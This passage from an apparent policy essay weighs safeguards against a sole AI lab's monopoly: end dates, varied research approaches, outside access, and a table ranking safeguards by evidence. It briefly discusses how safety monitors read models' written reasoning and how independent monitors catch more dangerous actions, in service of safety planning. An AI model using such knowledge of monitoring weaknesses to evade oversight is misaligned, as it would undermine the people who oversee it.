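A law could end the lab's exclusive position on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it. Forethought's draft treaty comes close to this by describing the project as an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the treaty does not require the replacement to allow competition, and the members could vote to change the date. Forethought lists avoiding the lock-in of major decisions where possible as one of the project's goals, but ranks it last in an approximate order of importance.

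Intelsat, the project's model, also began with interim agreements in 1964. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973, but Intelsat kept its dominant position. Serious private competition in international satellite service began only in the 1980s, after the United States decided to allow it. Calling an arrangement interim therefore does little unless something definite happens when the period ends.

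The Bell breakup worked quickly, partly because capable companies were ready to enter Bell's markets. A sole AI lab might leave no such companies, so the sponsor would have to build up outside groups several years before the end date. If none of them could train a competitive model two years before that date, the plan to end the lab's monopoly on schedule would probably fail.

An end date would have drawbacks even if it worked. The lab might neglect projects that would mature after the deadline, or hurry to build the most powerful system it could while still in charge. Competition might also return when AI was at its most dangerous.

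### The safety objection

Many people who favour a single project would object to these safeguards because they want fewer attempts to build powerful AI. Each attempt could produce a system that its developers cannot control, and one such system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each approach that reaches full power has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, then taking five to full power raises the risk to almost 10%.

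New approaches could also be harder to make safe. Developers have spent years learning how language models misbehave, and some of their monitoring methods rely on reading the models' written reasoning. A rival design might not produce any. It might also need far less computing power, so smaller groups, including criminals, could copy it once the idea became known.

Secrecy makes the conflict worse. Every outsider with access to models or results could leak them, and the lab must also protect any archive of dropped approaches. A short description of a better method may be easier to steal than a huge file of model weights. On this view, the lab should accept some risk of missing a better approach, since its main purpose is to avoid a disaster.

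The best reply is that a lab can try different methods without building more powerful systems. The four minority approaches in the budget would train at a sixteenth of the main approach's scale. The sponsor could limit their abilities as well as their computing power, and pause any trial that did unexpectedly well on tests of dangerous skills. Most of these trials would probably produce systems weaker than the lab's main model, so they would add much less risk than the five full-power approaches in the example.

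Pursuing a variety of approaches could also make the project safer, because the present one may turn out to be very hard to control. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". If it proved close to impossible for language models, the lab would have to stop or take the risk unless it had a tested alternative, which might give it a safer way to continue.

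The case is even stronger for safety research, where one method can catch what another misses. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in ten. Two monitors with independent weaknesses would both miss only one in 100, while two with the same weaknesses would still miss one in ten. Much of this research can be done on existing models, so it need not make AI more powerful. Competing companies currently have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety work, and Amodei argues that they copy each other's good practices to attract staff. A sole lab would lose these pressures and have to replace them.

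This reply is weakest for the approaches that most need help. An approach that shows its value only at a large scale needs the kind of trial that a safety limit would forbid. Success also makes method harder to separate from capability. If a minority approach learned as much from 5% of the computing power as the main approach did from 80%, the lab would have found what it was looking for, but it would also have created a powerful system of an unfamiliar kind. Tests designed for language models might not detect that system's abilities in time.

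Safety research can also raise capability, since a model that follows instructions better is usually more useful. Vetting outside researchers would reduce leaks, but it might also exclude the people least likely to agree with the lab. A sponsor very worried about catastrophe could therefore reasonably protect variety in safety research and small trials while strictly limiting large trials of new approaches. These limits would increase the risk of lock-in.

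### Which safeguards have the best support

No one has tested any of these safeguards in a sole AI lab, so any ranking involves judgement. The table lists them from strongest to weakest evidence.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main doubt | Does it depend on the sponsor's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Bell's patent licences in 1956 | They helped little where outsiders also needed Bell's network | Yes, except for what is already public |
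| Stop rules that tolerate failure | The lemonade-stand experiment and the Howard Hughes comparison | The scientists also had more money and freedom | Yes |
| End date | The breakups of Bell and IG Farben | Neither followed a date set in advance | Less, if a law ends the monopoly automatically |
| Two laboratories | Los Alamos and Livermore | There was no similar programme with one laboratory | Yes, unless the second has its own supporters |
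| Reserved share | Models, the implosion group and Operation Warp Speed | The lottery part rests mainly on simulations | Yes |
| Few approval layers | Models and ARPA-E's programme directors | The benefit depends on how reviewers make mistakes | Yes |
| Keeping dropped approaches | Implosion and the molten-salt reactor | People remember the approaches that proved useful | Yes, unless others hold copies |
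| Reviewers who can move money | The Human Brain Project's mediators | They could only recommend changes | Less, if their powers come from law |
| Different research agents | Models of human groups and early AI experiments | No one has shown that it leads to better research choices | Yes |

These measures are ordered by the quality of their evidence, but a sponsor might reasonably begin elsewhere. Keeping archives and limiting approval layers have weaker evidence behind them than setting an end date, but they cost little and are easy to reverse if they do harm. The reserved share is also worth trying early because it would show how many serious alternatives there were.

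Most of these safeguards would be promises by the people they were meant to restrain. Forethought argues that checks on a central project's power would be a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure of competition. Legal powers for reviewers and an automatic end date would be harder to remove, although a government that controlled the project could still change the law. Published results and released models would be hardest to take back, because people outside the project would already have them, but the safety objection is also strongest against releasing them.
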